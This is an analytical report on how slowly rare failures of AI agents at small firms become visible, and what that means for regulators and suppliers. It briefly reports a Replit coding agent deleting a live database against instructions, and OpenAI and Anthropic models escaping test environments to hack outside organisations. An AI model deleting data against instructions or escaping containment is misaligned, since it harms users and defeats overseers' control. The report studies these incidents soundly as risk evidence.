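Suppose that each year an agent causes a serious failure, such as sending a firm's savings to a fraudster, at one in every 100,000 firms that use it. The United States has about 6 million firms with employees. If 1% of them use the agent, that is 60,000 firms and an expected 0.6 failures a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a year with none is e^−0.6, or 55%. At 25% adoption, the expected number is 15 and a year with none is almost impossible, even though the agent is no more dangerous.

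A record without failures puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If each firm has a chance p of a failure, the chance that none of n firms has one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of no failures is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a year without failures at 60,000 firms, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 20,000, five times the true figure in the example. A regulator who expected adoption to reach 25% would have to allow for up to 75 failures a year.

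Small trials reveal even less. If a software supplier tested an agent with 3,000 customers for six months and none had a serious failure, each customer's six-month risk could still be 1 in 1,000.

These limits also assume that the agent stays the same. If its supplier replaces the underlying model every three months, 60,000 firms give each version only 15,000 firm-years of use, where a firm-year is one firm using the agent for a year. A clean record for one version then rules out only risks above 1 in 5,000 a year. Some of the old version's record will apply to the new one, but it is hard to know how much.

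### Side effects that drug trials missed

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. *Correlation versus Causation?*, a paper on a painkiller's side effects, explains that companies win approval with studies of 3,000 to 6,000 patients or fewer, too few to detect a reaction that affects about 1 in 10,000. It cites an estimate that reliably detecting rare reactions would take about 600,000 people using a drug for a year.

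*Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reviews the history of RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. A few infants in the trials developed intussusception, in which the intestine folds into itself and can become blocked, but there were too few cases to show that the vaccine was responsible. Experts recommended watching for it after launch. Less than a year after the launch, 15 reports of intussusception to a national monitoring system led officials to suspend vaccination. A follow-up study found about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the vaccine left the American market.

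The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants and found no link to the condition. Monitoring after launch found roughly one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants in some countries.

The number of reports alone would have been misleading. One of the newer vaccines drew 160 reports of intussusception in the United States in about 20 months, more than ten times the number that led to RotaShield being stopped. But about 74 infants in 100,000 develop the condition in their first year anyway, and investigators found no more reports than they expected from that rate. They also noticed that cases clustered in the first week after vaccination, and later studies found a small extra risk.

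Nobody has a comparable figure for how often small firms normally make mistakes. Owners already pay false invoices and file incorrect tax returns. To tell whether agents make these mistakes more common, investigators would need to know how many firms use agents and how often similar firms make the same mistakes without them.

Even in medicine, with its reporting systems, warnings can take years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that for drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the median time from launch was four years to the first reported reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the American regulator approved early. The regulator later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings, with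 a median delay of 2.2 years.

People may discover agents' faults sooner, because software can log every action and some mistakes show up the same day. But a wrong tax treatment could still go unnoticed until an audit several years later.

### When the first users are unusual

People who volunteer for drug studies can differ from other patients, for instance by being more health-conscious. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, also warn that an average can hide a group at much higher risk. Both problems apply to agents, whose early users chose to try them and are often technical firms with skilled staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI of some kind, about three times the share among all firms. A programmer whose agent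 deletes the wrong files can probably restore them from a backup, but a shop may have no backup, and a clinic may not notice that its agent has moved the wrong patient's appointment.

Suppose the first 60,000 firms to use agents are 57,000 software and consulting firms, with a serious failure at 1 in 100,000 each year, and 3,000 shops and clinics, with one at 1 in 10,000. The expected number of serious failures is 0.87 a year. If adoption then reaches 1.5 million firms, of which 1.35 million are shops and clinics, the expected number rises to about 137 a year. A forecast based on the average failure rate among the early firms would have been 22.

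The bias can also run the other way. Technical firms give agents larger jobs and more access, so they may suffer failures that a shop would never see if its agent only sends reminders. Skilled staff also look harder for mistakes. Hammad and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine, where doctors find more side effects in the patients they watch most closely. Early records are therefore more useful if they include the kind of firm, the task and how closely people checked the agent's work.

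### AI companies as their own first users

The companies that build AI agents use them most intensively. OpenAI's staff, for example, use Codex far more heavily than its customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies also use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

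A large company can run more agent tasks than tens of thousands of small firms. Suppose its 5,000 employees each give agents 200 tasks a day, a total of 1 million, while 60,000 small firms each give them ten, a total of 600,000. A flaw in the model that appears once in 100 million tasks would appear at the company about every 100 days. But however many tasks it ran, the company would not learn how the agent handles a builder's handwritten delivery notes, because it has none.

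Early signs of flaws in the models themselves are likely to appear inside AI companies, and outsiders depend on those companies to disclose them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). But a company may keep an incident to itself to protect its reputation or trade secrets, so a lack of disclosures is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

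### What incident databases can show

Several public databases collect reports of AI failures, mostly from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of reports depends on how much AI is used, how often it causes harm and how likely someone is to report that harm. If reports of agent failures triple while the number of firms using agents grows fivefold, the failure rate per firm has fallen by 40%, provided the same share of failures gets reported. If publicity about agents has made reporting more likely, the rate has fallen further.

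A single database entry can also represent one case or thousands. As a test, Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for American conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000. Most of the increase came from a few entries that each covered many users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. Figures that a company publishes about its own users can therefore change the estimate more than a year of news reports.

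*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed source on agents, with 487 records from 2022 to September 2026 compiled from news, court records, security advisories and research. In 92 of these records, the agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents contains only attacks, so an agent could pass all of them and still fail in this way.

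In the registry, 54% of the records involving fully autonomous generative AI agents describe real harm, compared with 8% of those involving agents that need approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this gap as an effect of autonomy, for two reasons. The registry does not count agents that ran without trouble, and nearly all the records on agents that need approval come from researchers who demonstrated or disclosed a weakness, rather than from failures in ordinary use.

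Failures at small firms are the least likely to reach any database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, acknowledges that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. AI use is widespread among Finnish firms, but a failure at one of them may be reported only in a Finnish newspaper, if at all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that agents often fail silently, by producing plausible but wrong results, and that many legal disputes end in private settlements.

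Suppose owners recognise that the agent was the cause in half of all serious failures, and one in ten of those recognised failures becomes public. Then only 5% of serious failures become public. The table applies this rate to the earlier example of 6 million firms.

| Firms using agents | Failures expected in a year | Chance of no failures | Chance that none becomes public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.6 | 55% | 97% |
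| 5% | 3 | 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 6 | 0.2% | 74% |
| 25% | 15 | under 0.1% | 47% |

Even if a quarter of all firms used agents, there would be almost a 50% chance that the public heard of no serious failures that year.

### Who has to report failures

Laws could fill part of this gap by requiring reports, but existing ones cover few of the failures a small firm would have. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but only from December 2027. DLA Piper (2025) lists what counts as serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that ranks job applicants may be high-risk, but one that keeps the kitchen firm's books probably isn't.

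Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the office will also receive incident reports about systems it supervises directly, including those built by the company that made the underlying model. That should help it notice when a product fails in the same way in several countries. But Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine all the reports or to publish them.

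It is also unclear whether the Act covers failures during a company's own testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is assessing the two companies' replies about their incidents and could open formal investigations in December 2026.

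California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, according to the National Law Review. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the schedule as every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable one. This gives officials some information about the period before a model's release. The public gets much less, because the reports are exempt from records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that they go to the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed.

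The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, at 50 people injured or $1 billion in damage (MultiState, 2025). If an agent's mistake cost each small firm $10,000, it would have to affect 100,000 firms in one incident to reach that sum. Developers must also report some security breaches and losses of control, but many separate bookkeeping errors would not qualify.

### Job losses as a late sign

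Employment statistics do not depend on anyone reporting a failure, but they change late. Few American firms say AI has reduced their workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it. After accounting for those factors, it found no significant link between reductions and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. A survey could therefore show rapid growth in AI use well before any change in jobs.

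Agent use at small firms would barely change national employment at first, since these firms account for only about a quarter of American jobs. If 3% of them delegated work to agents and each then employed 5% fewer people, total employment would fall by about 0.04%, assuming the adopters were of average size. Ordinary monthly changes would easily hide a drop that small. Vacancies for bookkeepers and office clerks might show the change earlier, since a firm can decide not to replace someone who leaves.

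### When slow spread gives better warning

There is a strong case that slow adoption makes agents safer, because failures can appear while few firms are at risk. Monitoring caught a side effect of the RotaShield vaccine within a year of its launch, before many more infants had received it. A software supplier can act even faster by correcting or switching off an agent for every customer at once.

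The logistic curve shows how large this advantage can be. Let N be the number of firms, r the yearly failure rate and b the slope. While adoption is well below its ceiling, the expected number of failures by the time it reaches a share S is about

NrS/b

When adoption is slower, each failure takes longer to arrive, but more failures occur before agents reach any given share of firms. With 6 million firms and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, about 12 failures would occur before adoption reached 10% if the slope were 0.5, and about six if it were 1.0.

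A sudden jump in adoption removes most of the warning that slow uptake gives. If adoption grew steadily to 15% at a slope of 0.5, about 18 failures would occur before it reached that level. If it grew to 1% and a software update then took it to 15%, only about one failure would have occurred before the update.

Failures also have to be visible to serve as warnings. If only 5% became public, the 12 failures on the slow path would produce an average of 0.6 public reports, with a 55% chance of none. Slow adoption helps most when failures are common and obvious. A failure that struck 1 in 1,000 firms with agents each year would produce about 60 cases a year at 1% adoption, enough for suppliers to find and fix the cause before most firms had an agent.

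Slow uptake gives much less useful warning of dangers that grow with adoption. Few criminals will design invoices to fool agents if only one firm in a hundred uses an agent, but doing so may be profitable once a quarter of firms do. Agents will also deal with one another more often as they spread, and two agents could repeat an ordering mistake that a person on either side would have questioned. A long, clean record at low adoption would be weak evidence against either risk.

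Suppliers could get more warning from the same number of failures by pooling their records. If 60,000 firms bought agents from 30 equal-sized suppliers, each supplier would expect one serious failure every 50 years and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the suppliers would expect three every five years. With logs of what each agent did and a count of the firms using it, investigators could check whether those failures had a common cause. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that no standard yet exists for reporting agents' security incidents, so suppliers willing to share their records would first have to agree on what to record.

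## How much time regulators have

A warning sign helps only if regulators can act on it before most firms are exposed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that they rarely manage this. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). His example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but they could not foresee smog or the effects of leaded petrol.

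Agents are easier to change than cars, because a supplier can update the software for every customer in a day, but the firms that rely on them may be harder to change. If the kitchen firm's bookkeeper leaves and the owner gives all her work to an agent, a year later the firm may have nobody who knows how to do the accounts. A regulator who then suspended the agent would stop the firm from sending invoices.

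Collingridge advised choosing options that people can reverse quickly and cheaply. For agents, that might mean requiring suppliers to keep a log of every action and let customers move their records elsewhere. Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can know how much to spend on it without some forecast of the harm. But he thinks such forecasts are often possible. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could predict its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. Some failures of agents are just as foreseeable. For example, agents may pay false invoices, which fraudsters were sending long before agents could make payments.

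### Lead time in years

Lead time is the period between the first clear evidence of a risk and the point at which exposure to it is widespread. On a logistic curve with slope b and a ceiling of 100%, the time adoption takes to rise from a share S₁ to a share S₂ is

[ln(S₂/(1 − S₂)) − ln(S₁/(1 − S₁))] / b

The table uses the slope of recent AI adoption, about 0.5 per year, and one twice as high.

| Evidence is clear at | Exposure is widespread at | Lead time, slope 0.5 | Lead time, slope 1.0 |
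|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% of firms | 50% of firms | 9.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 25% | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |

If regulators found the evidence when 1% of firms used agents, rather than 10%, they would have twice as long to act before half of all firms were exposed. But a rare failure would occur only a tenth as often at 1%. The arithmetic therefore also reflects Collingridge's dilemma, since regulators have the most time to act when they have the least evidence.

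Collecting the evidence also takes time. If a survey comes out nine months after its interviews, a lead time of 2.2 years shrinks to 17 months. In the fast scenario for small firms, the share delegating recurring work to agents rises from 10% in spring 2028 to 25% in summer 2029. In the middle scenario, the same rise takes just over three years and ends in mid-2034. In the slow scenario, the share never reaches 25%.

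### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers as examples of high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

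The last two columns of the table below show how far a hypothetical technology would have spread by each date if 10% of firms had been using it when the Commission made its proposal.

| Stage | Years since proposal | Adoption, slope 0.5 | Adoption, slope 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proposal, April 2021 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Act in force, August 2024 | 3.3 | 36% | 75% |
| Powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5.3 | 61% | 96% |
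| Stand-alone high-risk systems, December 2027 | 6.6 | 75% | 99% |
| High-risk systems in products, August 2028 | 7.3 | 81% | 99% |

At either slope, more than half of firms would have adopted the technology before the Commission could use its first powers over the underlying models.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for products. The amendments that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time and left the Act's excessive demands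 in place. During the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems, adoption could rise from 10% to 18% at a slope of 0.5, or to 30% at a slope of 1.0.

The EU amended the Act much faster than it wrote it. The amendments entered into force eight months after the Commission proposed them. They added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the date the new prohibitions took effect, about a year after the proposal. Few people would defend that use of AI, so a rule that threatened a popular bookkeeping agent would probably take longer.

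Regulators can use their existing powers without waiting for a new law. OpenAI's Dots should be among the systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. If a national authority asks the office to act on one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will. Even at a slope of 1.0, adoption would rise only from 10% to 13% in that time, although an investigation would add to the delay. National authorities generally supervise an agent that an accounting software company builds on another company's model, so several regulators could encounter the same fault in that model separately.

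### One faster case and one slower one

*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares dangers that society controlled early with others that it controlled late. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified organism might escape and spread. Researchers paused the experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. This happened before there were products to withdraw or customers to object. Only a few scientists were involved, they knew one another, and public funders could refuse to pay for risky work.

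Car exhaust took much longer to control. Millions of cars were already on the road when Arie Haagen-Smit discovered in the 1950s how exhaust produced the smog over Los Angeles. Congress did not pass strict national limits until 1970. Scientists needed time to confirm a kind of harm nobody had known about, and the car industry had strong reasons to dispute it.

Agents have something in common with both cases. Millions of small firms may use them, as millions of people drove cars, but only a few companies make the most capable models. Requirements for those companies could take effect much sooner than requirements for every shop owner. Regulators would still need to define which products the requirements cover. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that rules can easily miss their target. A law on "AI agents" might cover an old program that mails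 payment reminders but not an agent sold as "smart bookkeeping".

### Using the gap to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes a more hopeful view of the delay. She describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

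The buffer exists because the first model with a given ability costs far more than later models that match it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Toner notes that an ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Keeping such an ability from criminals permanently would therefore require controls on more and more people. She prefers to lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release somewhat and testing models earlier for dangerous abilities.

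Bernardi and colleagues divide the preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. For example, criminals might design invoices to fool bookkeeping agents. Banks could make the fraud harder to attempt by checking who owns an account before it receives money. Software suppliers could defend their customers by making agents ask before paying a new account. If money still went missing, an insurer could refund it before the firm missed payroll.

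Slow adoption gives regulators more time to respond to harms that grow with the number of firms using agents, such as this fraud or job losses. If a few firms in a city replace their bookkeepers, the city could begin retraining other bookkeepers before most employers follow. However, governments may not use the extra time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

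Slow adoption by small firms does not lengthen Toner's buffer, though, because the buffer ends when criminals can get the capability. Slow adoption may even leave small firms more exposed, since they are also slow to adopt defences. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports a survey for the OECD of about 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Of these firms, 46% had minimal or no digital security measures, and 7% had an outside expert check their security at least once a year. The firms all used online platforms and were not a representative sample, so firms that do less online may be even less prepared.

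### Harms that do not wait for adoption

A few users can do great damage with an agent that hardly any businesses have adopted. If 100 million people can use an agent and one in 10 million would try to attack a power company with it, there are ten potential attackers, even if no small firm uses it. The share of firms using agents is almost useless for judging this risk, and a regulator who waited for that share to reach 10% could be years late.

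If a harm starts inside an AI company, there may be no customers yet, and so no lead time to measure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked other organisations after escaping from test environments, and that danger did not depend on sales to small firms. Lawfare argues that government reviews focused on releases miss some of the most serious future risks, because those might come from companies' internal use of AI. Toner also does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control. Society has long adapted to criminals with better tools, but it has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

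These risks strengthen the case for acting early, but they do not justify every early control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limits on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits could be enforced only because the weapons need enriched uranium, and a model that runs on an ordinary computer needs no material that is so easy to control. Toner makes an exception for rules aimed at the most advanced models, since training them still takes huge computing clusters that only a few companies can build. Regulators can inspect such a company before it has any customers, but protection against a cheap, widely available model has to come mostly from better defences.

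### Whether rules slow small firms down

Rules can also change how quickly firms adopt agents. Compliance, like set-up, is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small companies most. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports an estimate that complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules costs about €29,300 a year per system. Taken at face value, that is €5,860 per worker for a developer with five employees and €59 for one with 500.

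Parts of the Act are meant to reduce this burden. Fines for small and medium-sized firms are capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, and fines for larger firms at the higher. The 2026 amendments extend a simpler form of quality management from the smallest suppliers of high-risk systems to all small and medium-sized ones. They also relax the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, after officials found that it was a particular burden on smaller firms. Small suppliers get priority in the AI Office's planned "sandbox", where companies can test systems under a regulator's supervision. National authorities have until 2 August 2027 to set up their own sandboxes, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

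The amendments extend some of this relief to companies with up to 750 employees, 15 times this forecast's limit for a small firm. Most of the relief helps companies that build AI systems, but the kitchen firm only uses an agent, and probably not a high-risk one. The Act would affect its owner mainly through what her supplier charges and what it decides not to sell in Europe.

Experience with the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, suggests that such costs fall hardest on small companies. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies with more and less exposure to European markets before and after enforcement began in 2018. It estimated that the law reduced exposed companies' profits by 8% on average. The loss was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. *Privacy and Market Concentration*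 (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors within a week of enforcement, and were more likely to drop small suppliers. But most of that effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. Neither study measured whether small firms gave up useful software.

Surveys suggest that rules are an obstacle for small firms, though rarely the main one. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* cites an OECD report from December 2025 in which 26% of small and medium-sized firms had trouble understanding digital regulations, half lacked skills, and 40% named maintenance costs. In the OECD's 2026 survey, Bianchini and colleagues found that only 13% named regulatory complexity as an obstacle, while 39% named maintenance costs and 38% lack of time to train. The surveys covered different firms,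 so the lower figure does not show that the rules became clearer.

Adoption also varies widely under the same EU law. In 2025, 42% of Danish enterprises used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones. The AI Act cannot explain that gap, although it could still be holding both countries back. Many owners may not know the rules well enough to be deterred by them. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* found that a third or fewer of the small and medium-sized firms using generative AI were training staff, setting guidelines or looking into the legal issues.

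The opposite view is that clear rules speed up adoption, because owners and suppliers then know what they must do and who pays for mistakes. The Commission says its AI measures will strengthen uptake. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* presents the delay to the high-risk rules partly as a way to give companies technical standards before their duties begin. Inc. Arabia reports that 35% of firms in the OECD's 2026 survey asked for simpler rules and 23% for clearer guidance and tools. Help also has to reach firms, and 65% of those that had received no public support for going digital did not know that any existed.

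Both effects can be large for the five-worker firm in the earlier example, which gained only $180 a year from its agent. If its owner values her time at $40 an hour, spending four and a half hours reading regulations would cancel the first year's gain. If a clear rule made the supplier pay for the agent's mistakes, and she therefore checked its work for 45 minutes a week instead of an hour, she would save time worth $520 a year.

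No trial has measured which effect is larger for agents, and the answer also affects how much time regulators have. If rules lowered the slope of adoption from 0.5 to 0.4, the rise from 10% to 50% of firms would take 5.5 years instead of 4.4. If rules raised it to 0.7, the rise would take 3.1 years. A government that makes agents easier for small firms to trust will therefore have less time to find out whether the agents are trustworthy.

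## Which firms and suppliers carry the risk

A failing agent can harm firms other than the one that uses it. If a bank's agent freezes the wrong accounts, the bank's customers cannot pay their staff, and a fault in one accounting package can stop thousands of shops from sending invoices at once. While large and technical firms are the main users of agents, they suffer most of the direct failures. As small firms adopt agents, many may depend on the same few suppliers. Firms without agents avoid direct failures, but criminals can still use AI against them, and rivals with agents may take their customers.

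### Large and technical firms

Kharazian found that the 1% of businesses that supply most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Because these businesses are similar, a flaw in the way agents write software could affect many of them at once. Yu and colleagues scored how deeply S&P 500 companies use AI, and two-thirds of those using it in production or more deeply were technology companies.

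Large companies can usually absorb a mistake, but their mistakes can harm far more customers. A $100,000 loss would be minor for a bank, while the kitchen firm in the earlier example would lose a tenth of a year's output. But if the bank's agent wrongly froze one in every 1,000 of its 2 million business accounts, 2,000 firms would lose access to their accounts, including some that had never used an agent. Records that assign each failure to the company where it started would list the bank but not the 2,000 firms.

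### A thousand firms and one supplier

Suppose 1,000 small firms each have a 1% chance per year of an agent failure that costs $10,000. Together they would average ten failures and $100,000 in losses a year, whether or not the failures have a common cause. The table compares three cases. In the last two, a supplier's fault hits all its customers, and suppliers fail independently of one another. A one-in-100 year has losses so high that they occur about once a century.

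| Source of the failures | Expected failures a year | Chance of a year with none | Failures in a one-in-100 year | Cost of that year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each firm separately | 10 | under 0.01% | 18 | $180,000 |
| Five equal suppliers | 10 | 95% | 200 | $2 million |
| One supplier | 10 | 99% | 1,000 | $10 million |

Each owner's risk is 1% in every row, so owners have little reason to avoid the most popular supplier. The difference between rows matters to anyone who must help all the firms at once, such as an insurer or the local accountants. If 1,000 firms needed an accountant in the same week, many would have to wait, and the delay would add to their losses.

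Shared failures also give less warning. When firms fail from separate causes, about ten fail in the first year and investigators can study them, but when they all rely on one supplier, there is a 90% chance that none will fail in the first ten years.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If nine-tenths of each firm's risk came from its own set-up and one-tenth from the supplier, about nine firms would fail in a normal year, and all 1,000 would fail together about once in 1,000 years. Five years of claims would almost certainly cover only normal years.

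### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-documented failure of this kind came from security software, not an agent. CrowdStrike sells software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company published the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage spread widely because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. The share of firms that use a product can therefore be a poor guide to the harm the product can do.

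Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, from the CrowdStrike outage. The outage hit 125 of the 500, at an average cost of $44 million each. Six airlines lost about $860 million in total, or 0.5% of their yearly revenue, while 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, published its estimate five days after the outage, so the figures are rough. They also leave out the losses of small firms and of passengers who missed their flights.

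CrowdStrike responded partly by adding deployment layers and acceptance checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). A supplier of agents could likewise release each update in stages. If it updated ten of its 1,000 customers first and waited a day, a fault that stopped the agent immediately would hit ten firms instead of 1,000. But a fault that put one kind of expense in the wrong tax category could still reach all 1,000, because nobody would notice it within a day.

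### Who supplies the models

A few companies supply most of the models that businesses pay for. Kharazian's figures for October 2026 show that 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, while 56.8% paid for AI from any supplier. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the 56.8% total, so at least 28.6% of customers, or about half of those paying for AI, paid both companies. These customers have a spare supplier if one service stops, provided they can move their agents' instructions and access rights across.

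Estimates disagree about which AI model supplier receives the most business spending. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million and found that OpenAI took about 56% of spending on models, The Decoder reports. The executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. A mid-2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic first with 32%, followed by OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Each investor ranked the company it had invested in first, but both gave the top three suppliers more than three-quarters of the market.

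None of these figures shows which models ordinary small firms depend on. The owner of the kitchen firm may not know whose model its built-in agent uses, and two rival accounting packages may use the same model. If 1% of QuickBooks' 10 million business customers used its agent for real work, 100,000 firms would depend on the same package, whichever model it used.

Customers also tend to stay with a supplier. In the Menlo Ventures report, only 11% of teams had changed model suppliers in the past year. But new suppliers can grow quickly. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, and Kharazian expects a three-way race.

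### Different models, similar mistakes

More suppliers would protect firms better against outages than against errors of judgement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs with similar accuracy. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

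Forecasting tests also found closely related errors. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between agents using the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that agreement may have arisen because the models had seen the answers in training.

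How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will also agree more than chance predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Exam questions and forecasts also differ from bookkeeping. Still, an owner who pays for a second model to check the first should expect it to make some of the same mistakes. If her agent booked five of 100 invoices wrongly, a checker that independently missed one error in 20 would leave an average of 0.25 errors. But if the checker misread three of those five invoices in the same way as the agent, those three errors would remain.

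### When many firms decide by the same algorithm

Firms can be worse off sharing an algorithm even when it works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that hire in random order from the same applicants.

Suppose two kitchen firms each need a fitter, and one of three applicants is excellent. An owner using her own judgement picks the excellent applicant two times in three when choosing from all three, and three times in four when choosing from two. If both owners use their own judgement and the second chooses from the two applicants left, the first misses the excellent applicant a third of the time, and the second misses in a quarter of those cases. One of them therefore hires the excellent applicant 92% of the time.

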